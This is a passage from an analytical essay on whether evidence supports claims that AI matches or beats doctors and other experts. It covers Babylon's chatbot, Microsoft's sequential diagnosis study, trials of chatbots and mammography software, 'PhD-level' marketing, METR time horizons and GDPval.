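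The announcement's most impressive number was 98% accuracy on the conditions that GPs see most often, while the doctors ranged from 52% to 99%. Babylon had recalculated the results from the 100 cases, without running a new test, and given more weight to common conditions, so a few cases determined most of the score. One doctor's score fell from 81% to 52% largely because of a single missed diagnosis. The paper includes a warning about this, which the announcement omitted.

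In a November 2018 letter to *The Lancet*, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, Fraser, Coiera and Wong wrote that Babylon had no convincing evidence that its system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that it might do significantly worse. Babylon's chief scientist replied, in a statement quoted by *Management in Practice*, that the company had never meant to claim its AI could beat doctors "in natural settings". That was a fair description of Babylon's paper, but not of what Parsa had told the public about top-rated clinicians.

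*A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020), a peer-reviewed version of the study, appeared two years later. It omits the exam comparison and calls for studies in real clinics, followed by randomised trials and monitoring in routine use.

### The regulators and the end of Babylon

In 2018 Britain's Advertising Standards Authority banned advertisements for Babylon's GP at Hand service as misleading, Pulse reported. One of the complaints it upheld, which did not concern how well the AI diagnosed, was that the advertisements did not make clear that patients would have to leave their existing GP.

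The chatbot was a Class 1 medical device, the category for low-risk products, according to MedCity News. Manufacturers certify most such devices without an outside assessor. Iacobucci (2020), in *Row over Babylon's chatbot shows lack of regulation*, found that four regulators oversaw AI in British healthcare but that accountability was still lacking.

David Watkins, a hospital cancer specialist, had spent three years posting videos of the chatbot's mistakes. In one test, a fictitious 67-year-old smoker reported chest pain, and the app suggested an inflamed stomach or a sickle cell crisis. Babylon called Watkins a "troll" and said that he had found genuine errors in only 20 of his 2,400 tests. That rate, less than 1%, is weak evidence about the app's safety for ordinary users, because Watkins was looking for failures and Babylon decided which of them counted.

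The medicines and medical devices regulator took him more seriously. People had already been using the chatbot for years when the regulator's officials met him in October 2020. In a letter that December, seen by The Independent, the officials wrote that his concerns were "all valid and ones that we share".

Babylon went public in 2021 at a valuation of $4.2 billion. In August 2023 its American business entered bankruptcy and its British one went into administration, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Once a 'unicorn,' Babylon Health sells UK business to eMed*. eMed bought the British service for £500,000, according to HLTH's *Bankrupt digital health company Babylon sells U.K. assets for just $620,000* (2023). Babylon failed because of debt and a shortage of cash, so its collapse isn't evidence that the chatbot was inaccurate.

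### Microsoft's sequential test

Microsoft's researchers wanted a harder test than medical exams, on which AI models already had nearly perfect scores. For *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), they used 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The journal chooses these cases for their difficulty and teaching value. The researchers set aside the latest 56 as a test set and did not look at them while developing the system.

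Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. One described a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat and swollen, bleeding area around the tonsils had not improved with antimicrobial drugs. The physician or AI could then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis.

A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", had the full case file and revealed only what the participant asked for. It refused vague requests and did not interpret results. If a participant ordered a test that the real doctors had never done, the gatekeeper generated a plausible result. In early trials it had answered "Not Available", but this showed participants that they were on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

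The researchers also estimated the cost of each investigation, counting a round of questions as a $300 doctor's visit and taking test prices from a large American health system's 2023 price list. The orchestrator assigned one of its imaginary doctors to argue for cheaper tests and another to challenge the leading theory. In one case, a hospital patient being treated for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the orchestrator, OpenAI's o3 model suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong after spending $3,431. With the orchestrator, it asked the patient about hand sanitiser and got the diagnosis right for $795.

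Another copy of o3 graded the final diagnoses from 1 to 5, using a scale that physicians had written. A diagnosis counted as correct if it scored at least 4, meaning that treatment would be largely the same as for the journal's diagnosis. Using o3 to grade a system built on o3 could bias the scores, so Microsoft's own physicians graded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones. They disagreed with the AI grader on only five, and in four of those they thought its grade was too low. The paper doesn't report whether these physicians knew which diagnoses came from the software.

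### The doctors behind "four times"

The 21 physicians in the study practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They could not use search engines, AI models or other online medical information, and King and Nori add that the physicians had no access to colleagues or textbooks. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They averaged 36 cases at 11.8 minutes per case, or about seven hours of work.

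The physicians got 19.9% of the diagnoses right, and the best of them reached 41%. They saw only the 56 test cases, while Microsoft's 85.5% covers all 304, but this hardly changes the comparison because a standard version of the orchestrator scored 83.9% on those 56. Even allowing for the small number of cases, the orchestrator's true accuracy on similar cases would probably be above 70%. Most of the test cases appeared after the models' training ended, so memorisation can't explain the result. Microsoft's system had a real and very large lead over these doctors, which Babylon never established for its own software.

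Most of the diagnostic ability came from OpenAI's model, o3, which scored 78.6% without the orchestrator. Microsoft's main improvement was to the cost, but its announcement combined results from two versions of the system. King and Nori reported 85.5% accuracy and also wrote that the system had cost less than the physicians. The version that scored 85.5% cost $7,184 per case, more than twice the physicians' $2,963. A cheaper version cost $2,396 per case and scored 79.9%, still four times the physicians' accuracy, so Microsoft could have based both claims on that version.

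The "four times" figure depends heavily on how hard the cases were for doctors. If doctors solve 20% of the cases, a perfect system can be five times as accurate. In Babylon's test, the doctors listed the right condition 83.9% of the time, so even a perfect system could have been only 1.2 times as accurate. A company can therefore get a more impressive ratio by choosing cases that doctors usually get wrong. The same system could look far better than doctors on rare diseases but ordinary on common complaints such as sore throats.

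Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the patients in their cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who was well. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 tired patients have a rare disease, and that software finds 85% of such cases but wrongly diagnoses the disease in 5% of everyone else. It would find about four of the sick patients and frighten about 50 others, some of whom might then have a biopsy.

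The researchers also acknowledge that real doctors can look things up and refer patients to specialists, and that the prices used in the study leave out many costs. King and Nori described the system as a research demonstration, not approved for clinical use, and said that Microsoft was working with health organisations to test it. These caveats appear well below the announcement's opening claim. Mikhail (2025), in *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*, put "four times more accurately than doctors" in the headline but did not mention there that the doctors were generalists working from memory.

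### What a fair human baseline needs

Both companies reported their comparisons with doctors in much more detail than most AI developers report human comparisons. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of human baselines for questions about images, audited 101 benchmark reports. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI's. Microsoft's paper meets this standard fairly well. Babylon's announcement called its seven doctors "highly-experienced", but the 2018 paper describes them only as GPs hired as temporary staff.

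The doctors in a test can be the wrong comparison even when the company reports who they were. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer will refer the patient to a specialist, so a test that forbids referral measures something family doctors don't normally do. Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams. The answer key for these cases consists of diagnoses that doctors eventually reached with help from colleagues and laboratories, so the team's result is already known. Microsoft showed that its software could reach many of the same diagnoses, but it didn't show that the software could solve cases doctors had been unable to solve.

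The experts should also have their usual tools. Microsoft had a good reason to ban search engines, since a search might have turned up the journal's published answers. It could have avoided the problem by giving the doctors offline textbooks and a colleague to call, or by using unpublished hospital cases. Doctors with these resources would probably have scored higher than 20%, though nobody knows by how much. If they had scored 40%, Microsoft's system would have been twice as accurate as the doctors instead of four times.

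Test cases should come from the work that the advertisement describes. A product that claims to diagnose like a GP should be tested on consecutive patients from ordinary practices, including those with nothing seriously wrong and those whose condition the software doesn't cover. Written cases are convenient but leave out a lot. Imperial College London's *Study calls for improved methods of testing AI symptom checkers* quotes researchers who concluded that such cases were serving neither the industry nor consumers. Simulated patients can also make software look better than it is. An opinion piece in BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that chatbots diagnose AI-simulated patients much better than they diagnose real people. Microsoft's gatekeeper answered questions in clinical language, more like a medical record than a worried patient.

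Independent experts should do the grading, and more than one should grade each case. In Babylon's study, the independent judge found 83% of the software's lists acceptable, while two of the company's own GPs accepted only 52% and 53%. The GPs were evidently not biased in Babylon's favour, but doctors disagree so much about what makes a good list that the choice of judge could decide the result.

Blinding the graders matters as much here as it would for DoNotPay's letters. Babylon did this by making the doctors pick conditions from the software's own list, so that their wording would not show which answers were theirs. But this also meant that the right answer was always on the list and the doctors couldn't give a fuller explanation. It would be better to let the doctors write freely and standardise the format afterwards.

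The right baseline depends on the claim, as these examples show.

| Claim | People to compare with | Their tools | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Diagnoses like a GP" | A random sample of GPs | Medical records, reference works and the option to refer | Consecutive patients at ordinary practices |
| "Solves rare cases like a specialist" | Specialists in the relevant fields | Colleagues, journals and laboratories | Difficult referrals, including some that turn out to be harmless |
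| "Helps your GP diagnose" | GPs working without the product | The same for both groups, apart from the product | Consecutive patients, assigned at random to GPs with or without it |

Babylon's evidence could have supported a much narrower claim about the exam: "In 51 practice cases, our software's top three suggestions included the right condition 40 times." Based on its test against doctors, the company could also have said that, for conditions the software covered, its advice on urgency was about as safe as that of seven GPs in role-played consultations. Neither statement would justify telling patients that the app's advice was on par with a top-rated clinician's.

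Microsoft needed to change less. It could have written that its system "solved difficult published cases about four times as often as generalists working without references or colleagues". It was also not selling the system at the time, so nobody could have bought it in place of a doctor. If Microsoft put its original sentence on a diagnostic app's page, many readers would take it as a promise about their own symptoms, and the company would need a study of patients like them to support it.

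## Two trials of AI in use: the public with chatbots, radiologists with screening software

Microsoft's diagnostic test measured what its software could do alone. A company that sells a health chatbot to the public, or software to hospitals for their doctors, needs to know how well people do when they use it. Their results can be very different from the software's own score. In two randomised trials published in early 2026, members of the public did not make better medical decisions with chatbots than without them, while radiologists using screening software caught more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists without it.

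### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

For the chatbot trial, doctors helped write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage (Reuters, 2026). In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. The researchers recruited 1,298 people online to match the make-up of the British adult population (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*). Andrew Bean, who led the trial, also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

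The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use any other source. Most of the control group used search engines. Participants had to say what was wrong with the patient and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to an emergency department.

The chatbots identified the condition in 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same chatbots identified it in less than 35% of cases, while people using search engines did so in more than 40%, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The chatbots alone recommended the right action just over 56% of the time, but people using them chose it about 44% of the time, no better than the control group, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*.

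Choosing the right action matters more to a patient than naming the illness. Users chose correctly only about 12 percentage points less often than the chatbots did alone, because the chatbots were often wrong too, even when they had the whole scenario. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that the AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. That describes the diagnoses well, but only partly explains the wrong choices of action.

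### Where the conversations went wrong

According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the chatbots incomplete or incorrect information, and that the chatbots sometimes gave misleading answers. Bean and colleagues add that the answers often mixed good and bad suggestions, which participants struggled to tell apart. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis.

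Moderate losses at each step can produce a large one overall. Suppose that users give the chatbot enough information in 70% of conversations, that it then names the right condition in 95% of those, and that users pick this condition out from the other suggestions half the time. These figures are invented, but they would leave users with the right answer in

0.70 × 0.95 × 0.50 ≈ 33%

of cases. A chatbot with perfect medical knowledge would raise this to only 35%, while one that always got the necessary facts out of its users would raise it to almost 48%.

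Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, both mentioning a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get medical help immediately. The other called the headache "terrible", and GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient. A doctor would probably have asked how quickly the pain came on, since a sudden, severe headache is a well-known sign of bleeding around the brain.

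The participants were not ill, so they may have tried less hard than someone who actually had a stiff neck. But they had a written account of the symptoms in front of them, which real patients don't have. It is hard to say whether the trial overstated or understated how useful chatbots are.

### Newer chatbots

The three models were current in late 2024 and are now well out of date. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with newer models, and most of the evidence on newer models comes from tests without real users.

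For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues sent vague opening messages from four fictional patients to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. One patient wrote "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and revealed only later that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin, a combination that can be fatal. All three models replied with home-care advice and no questions about long-term illness or medication.

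Across the four cases, 9 of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask questions first, no first reply gave advice that early. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. The researchers ran each case only once under each condition, so the counts are rough. They suggest that developers could easily get models to ask questions before giving advice, but would find it harder to get them to ask the important ones.

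Newer models also make mistakes when they have the full facts. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers 60 written cases. Hua and colleagues report that in more than half of the emergencies, OpenAI's health product advised seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes understated the urgency.

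*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports on Google's randomised study of a newer chatbot, in which 802 American adults used chatbots to prepare for medical appointments. Some used an agent that followed a set procedure for gathering facts and drawing up questions for the doctor. Others used a chatbot built on the same model but with minimal instructions. The agent helped more, which fits the view that the conversation is the weak point. Because every participant used a chatbot, Google could claim that its agent prepares patients better than a plain chatbot, but not that it prepares them better than they would prepare without one.

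### What a chatbot seller could say

The 95% score covers all three models together, so a company would need its own model's figure to advertise. If that figure were also 95%, the company could say that "given doctors' written descriptions of ten conditions, our model identified the condition 95% of the time". The claim would be accurate but risky on an app's download page, because most readers would expect to do about as well using the app themselves.

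The company could not use the trial to claim that its chatbot helps people work out what is wrong with them, or that it is as good as searching the web. Search users identified more conditions. The trial found no advantage for either group in choosing what to do, but that doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good. A search engine company would also have to be careful about citing the trial, because the control group chose its own sources and the trial did not test any particular search engine.

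Companies can avoid these problems by comparing models only with each other. In June 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in free ChatGPT, performed comparably to the company's most advanced models on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). The Oxford results don't contradict that claim, because it doesn't cover how well users do.

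### The Swedish mammography trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

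*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) used the rate of interval cancers as its main outcome. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some of them were already visible on the mammogram, and others had not yet developed. Interval cancers tend to be deadlier than cancers found at screening.

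Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group (about 93). The AI group's rate was 12% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with a true effect between 35% fewer interval cancers and 18% more. The trial was designed to test for non-inferiority with a margin of 20%, so the AI group narrowly passed.

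Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening catches, with interval cancers counted as misses. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and this difference was statistically significant. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the number of cancers found at screening as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, so the sensitivities are

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

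5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%

Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity would still have risen to about 78% if the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76. But some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient. Finding such a cancer raises sensitivity but may lead to treatment the woman did not need. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

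Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups, so the radiologists with AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms. They also did 44% less reading.

| Outcome | Claim the trial supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | "Radiologists using Transpara caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it" | "Transpara catches more cancers than radiologists" |
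| Interval cancers | "The rate of cancers between screenings was not more than 20% higher" | "Transpara prevents 12% of cancers between screenings" |
| Specificity | "No increase in false alarms" | "Fewer false alarms" |
| Reading workload | "44% less reading in a Swedish trial" | "Your hospital needs 44% fewer radiologists" |

The saving in the last row depends partly on the score at which a hospital decides to use fewer readers, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of earlier studies.

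ScreenPoint claimed more about interval cancers in its announcement than the trial showed. The headline of ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026) reports a "12% reduction in interval cancer rate using Transpara", and the text gives no margin of error. The text later calls the result a "noninferior reduction", which only readers who know some statistics would recognise as a caveat. In the United States, the headline would count as an establishment claim, but the trial it cites did not establish any reduction.

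ScreenPoint also advertised 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers, based on 43 cases with the software against 59 without it. If the software made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in more than one trial in ten. The company understated its best result by saying that sensitivity was "6.7% higher", when the difference was 6.7 percentage points, an increase of about 9%. Hospitals can check all this in the published paper, so the headline is less likely to mislead them than it is to mislead patients.

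Other companies cannot use this result to support claims about their own software. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), notes that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that the radiologists had moderate to high experience. Even ScreenPoint would need some evidence that the version it sells now is at least as good as the one used in 2021 and 2022.

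### With a radiologist or instead of one

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the Swedish trial. The number of readings fell by 44%, which means that the software replaced the second radiologist for nearly nine in ten women. ScreenPoint could therefore claim that one radiologist with Transpara can replace two for most mammograms in a programme like Sweden's, but not that Transpara can replace both.

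A Spanish study of the same software came closer to testing that. For 31,301 women, researchers compared ordinary double reading with a system in which no radiologist read the scans that Transpara rated low-risk, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*. This removed about two thirds of the scans from the radiologists' workload, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The system found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under double reading. But it also called back 14.8% more women for further tests and failed the non-inferiority test on that measure, according to a summary by France's Institut national du cancer. A seller could advertise the additional cancers found and the reduced workload, but would mislead buyers if it left out the extra callbacks.

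Google has compared its mammography software alone with a human reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that on 115,973 old British mammograms, the software caught 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader caught 43.7%. These figures are not comparable with Sweden's, partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and so had more time to discover missed cancers. The researchers then ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care, and had to adjust its threshold for flagging scans as suspicious because the new scans differed from the old ones. The comparison with the human reader supports a claim about the software's performance on the old scans, but a hospital would still need to check the software on its own scans.

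### When professionals gain nothing

The Swedish radiologists' success with AI may not extend to other professionals. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through six difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

A much larger trial in Kenya followed real patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 103 clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, treated 9,691 patients with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment, the results favoured the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The maker of such a tool could say that the trial found no sign of harm, but not that patients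 recovered more often with the tool.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can look at a suspicious spot and judge it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one. This would explain why AI helped the radiologists in Sweden but not the 50 doctors, though nobody has tested it directly.

The explanation fits a trial with 68 medical students less well. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model got 77.5% of diagnoses right, against 32.4% for those without, and in one case nobody in the control group found the right diagnosis. Perhaps the students knew enough to describe a case properly but so little rheumatology that accepting the model's suggestion usually improved their answer.

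In another experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of even the very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real product would, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to daily practice. But doctors can repeat a model's errors, so a company that wants to claim "doctors diagnose better with our software" has to test doctors using it, including on cases the software gets wrong.

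## Claims of PhD-level expertise in general-purpose assistants

Babylon and Microsoft compared their software with doctors. The makers of general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sell one product for almost every kind of question, and some have compared theirs with experts in every field.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that using it was like talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. He said GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high-school student and GPT-4 like a college student. NBC News used a similar phrase, "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", in its headline, and Florida quoted the phrase in a June 2026 complaint against OpenAI.

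The phrase is a claim about ability, not status, since nobody would think that ChatGPT has a doctorate. The word "expert" also suggests reliability, and "in your pocket" hints that the user won't have to find an expert elsewhere.

With GPT-5, ChatGPT sent some questions to a fast model and others to a slower one that reasoned for longer. The switch between them failed for part of the launch period, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Even if the comparison with an expert was fair for the slower model, a customer whose question went to the fast one might not have got what Altman described.

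### Promises and warnings

Google also advertised "PhD-level reasoning" when it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, citing the model's scores on two benchmarks of difficult academic questions. Anthropic's marketing is more modest. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), it describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", a claim about quality that doesn't mention a profession.

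OpenAI's more recent advertising relies more on examples than on credentials. Florida's complaint describes a 2026 campaign in which ChatGPT helps a family run a 2,000-acre farm by recording harvests, mapping where to plant seed and diagnosing crop problems. Other advertisements show it fixing cars and pricing products for a tamale business. These advertisements still compare ChatGPT to experts in a sense, since a farmer might otherwise pay an agronomist to look at the crops, but their claims are much easier to test than a claim of "PhD-level" expertise.

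All three companies also warn users that their assistants make mistakes. ChatGPT displays a short reminder to check important information, and Claude and Gemini have carried similar ones. OpenAI goes further in its terms of use, telling customers not to treat its answers as a substitute for professional advice.

ChatGPT's short warning that it can make mistakes is consistent with the "PhD-level" slogan, because people with doctorates make mistakes too. But the warning gives no error rate, so a user who believed the slogan could read the warning and still expect about as many errors as from an expert. The terms of use do contradict the slogan, but few customers read them.

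### Is "PhD-level" a factual claim?

OpenAI needs no evidence for its "PhD-level" claim if the claim is puffery. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) calls a very similar line, "Like an expert in your pocket", puffery. Sayyed regards it as aspirational language that nobody could prove false and that ordinary consumers don't take seriously.

There is a good case for this view. Universities award doctorates in particular subjects, not in "anything", so a listener can tell that Altman was exaggerating. He was also describing how it felt to talk to GPT-5, and a feeling is hard to disprove. Two people with doctorates in the same subject can differ greatly in ability, so it isn't clear which of them a chatbot would have to match.

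On the other hand, a doctorate is a qualification with a fairly well understood meaning. Altman also put it at the top of a scale, above high school and college, which encourages listeners to take it as a measurement. A claim can be imprecise and still be false. If GPT-5 had made mistakes that a second-year chemistry student would recognise in most conversations about chemistry, few people would have accepted that "PhD-level" was only a figure of speech.

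Companies also weaken the puffery defence when they tie the phrase "PhD-level" to a test. One of the benchmarks that Google cited comes from *GPQA* (Rein and colleagues, 2023), a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered about 65% of the full set correctly. A company whose model scores 90% on a harder selection of those questions can hardly argue that "PhD-level" has no specific meaning, because it has a measurement and a human baseline, even if the baseline comes from a slightly different set.

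Google's version is therefore closer to an establishment claim, so the cited scores would have to support it. They support the claim that the product answers difficult science questions as well as people with doctorates. But a doctorate mainly certifies that its holder has spent several years on an unsolved problem and persuaded examiners that the result is new and correct. As with the bar exam, the questions test knowledge that, in people, usually accompanies the relevant skill.

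Altman's sentence on its own is probably puffery, but "PhD-level" next to a benchmark score is probably a factual claim. Sayyed's test gives a similar result. He accepts that an express, falsifiable claim, such as that a system "matches clinical baselines", needs substantiation. For implied claims, he wants the FTC to produce surveys or tests of how consumers read each advertisement. OpenAI's slogan would be well suited to such a survey. Researchers could show it to a few hundred ChatGPT users and ask whether they would expect a specialist to agree with ChatGPT's answers.

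Sayyed also points out that the FTC hesitates to act against cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because disappointed customers go elsewhere. ChatGPT is cheap and people use it constantly. However, people who need an expert usually can't judge an expert's answer well, and Sayyed concedes that some answers are harder to evaluate than others.

### The best results and the worst ones

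If original research is the standard for PhD-level expertise, some AI systems now exceed it. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI, reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859.

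Later results from other models don't substantiate what Altman said about GPT-5 in August 2025, because an advertiser needs evidence for the product it is selling when it makes the claim. They also show what models can do at their best. In October 2026, OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the company had given its unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Succeeding on 9% of open problems is extraordinary, and mathematicians can discard the failures because they can check a proof, but a customer with a question about a pension often can't tell whether the answer she received is right.

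*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The researchers wrote the questions starting from ones that some model had already answered wrongly. The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the average fell to 86%.

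The models failed at least once on about 14% of the questions, most of which they usually got right. If they had failed on the same 3% every time, requiring consistency would not have lowered their scores, and users could have learned which questions to avoid. A good answer to one test question therefore gives a customer only weak evidence that an assistant is reliable.

The questions came from known failures, so 86% isn't an estimate of everyday reliability. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as reading something off a picture, so people who only type text will run into fewer of these errors. But a company that promises an expert in any subject can't easily exclude pictures, particularly if its advertisements invite users to have their crops diagnosed.

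### From single answers to whole jobs

As with the tax chatbot's 20 judgments, small error rates add up over a long job. At 97% per step, close to the single-try scores on Kelly and colleagues' exam, an assistant's chance of getting 20 independent steps right, with nobody correcting its errors, is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

To complete 95% of such jobs without an error, the assistant would need to be right about 99.7% of the time at each step, which means making a tenth as many errors as it does now. A benchmark that scores single answers would hardly show this improvement, because the score would rise by less than three points.

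Human experts aren't right 99.7% of the time either, at least on the first attempt. They manage long jobs partly by noticing when a figure looks odd and going back to check it. Catching and fixing half of its errors would raise the assistant's chance of completing the job to 74%, and fixing nine in ten would raise it to 94%. So two products with the same accuracy per step can differ greatly in how often they finish a job correctly, depending on how well they check their work.

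METR, a research group, tests AI models on whole tasks. It times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026) reported that this "time horizon" now reaches up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. In March 2025 the best figure was about an hour.

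A seller could easily turn this into "does three days of an expert's work". The statement would leave out that the model fails on half of the tasks of that length. METR chose 50% because it can estimate that point most precisely with a limited number of tasks, and it has also published figures for 80%. For the best model of March 2025, the horizon was 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. A simple curve fits both points:

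p ≈ h ÷ (h + t)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of the task. If the same curve applied to a model with a 27-hour horizon, its reliability would look like this:

| Chance of success | Length of task for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | about 7 hours |
| 95% | about 1.4 hours |
| 99% | about 16 minutes |

The figures in the lower rows are rough, because newer models' curves may have a different shape and faults in the tasks make success rates near 100% hard to measure. Still, a buyer who wants 99% reliability should expect it only on jobs much shorter than the headline figure.

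A 50% success rate isn't necessarily bad, because skilled people also fail at long tasks. METR found that models usually match or beat the people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. A company could honestly compare its model with skilled programmers on those tasks if it gave both success rates, but it couldn't extend the claim to law or medicine.

### OpenAI's comparison with professionals

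The closest thing to a test of Altman's claim is GDPval, which OpenAI itself published seven weeks after the GPT-5 launch. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and accountants, in nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, each with a professional's finished work. A typical task took about seven hours. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the model's work with the human's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

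GPT-5 won or tied about 40% of the comparisons. The best model in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half. So by OpenAI's own measure, professionals usually preferred an experienced colleague's work to that of GPT-5, the model Altman had just compared with experts.

Later models did much better. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons, and in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9%. With GPT-5.2, the company began to say that its model performed at or above the level of human experts on these tasks.

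These figures count ties as well as wins, so a model that wins or ties exactly half the time is slightly worse than the professionals. If two equally good professionals competed and graders declared a tie in a fifth of cases, each would win 40% and tie 20%, for a combined 60%. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of the time, which puts it ahead of the professionals at any plausible rate of ties.

GDPval is good evidence for a claim about ability. It compares the model with experienced people doing their own kind of work, and graders from the same occupation judge the results without knowing who produced them. But each task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the model delivers its work once. It doesn't have to notice that the client has described the problem wrongly, or decide that it shouldn't take the job.

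The win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losing answers were. If GPT-5.5 lost 15% of comparisons because its formatting was dull, customers have little to worry about, but if some of those answers contained a dangerous dose, a high win rate would not make the product safe. An insurer deciding whether to cover a professional considers how serious the worst mistakes are as well as how often clients are pleased, and a buyer comparing software with a professional should do the same.

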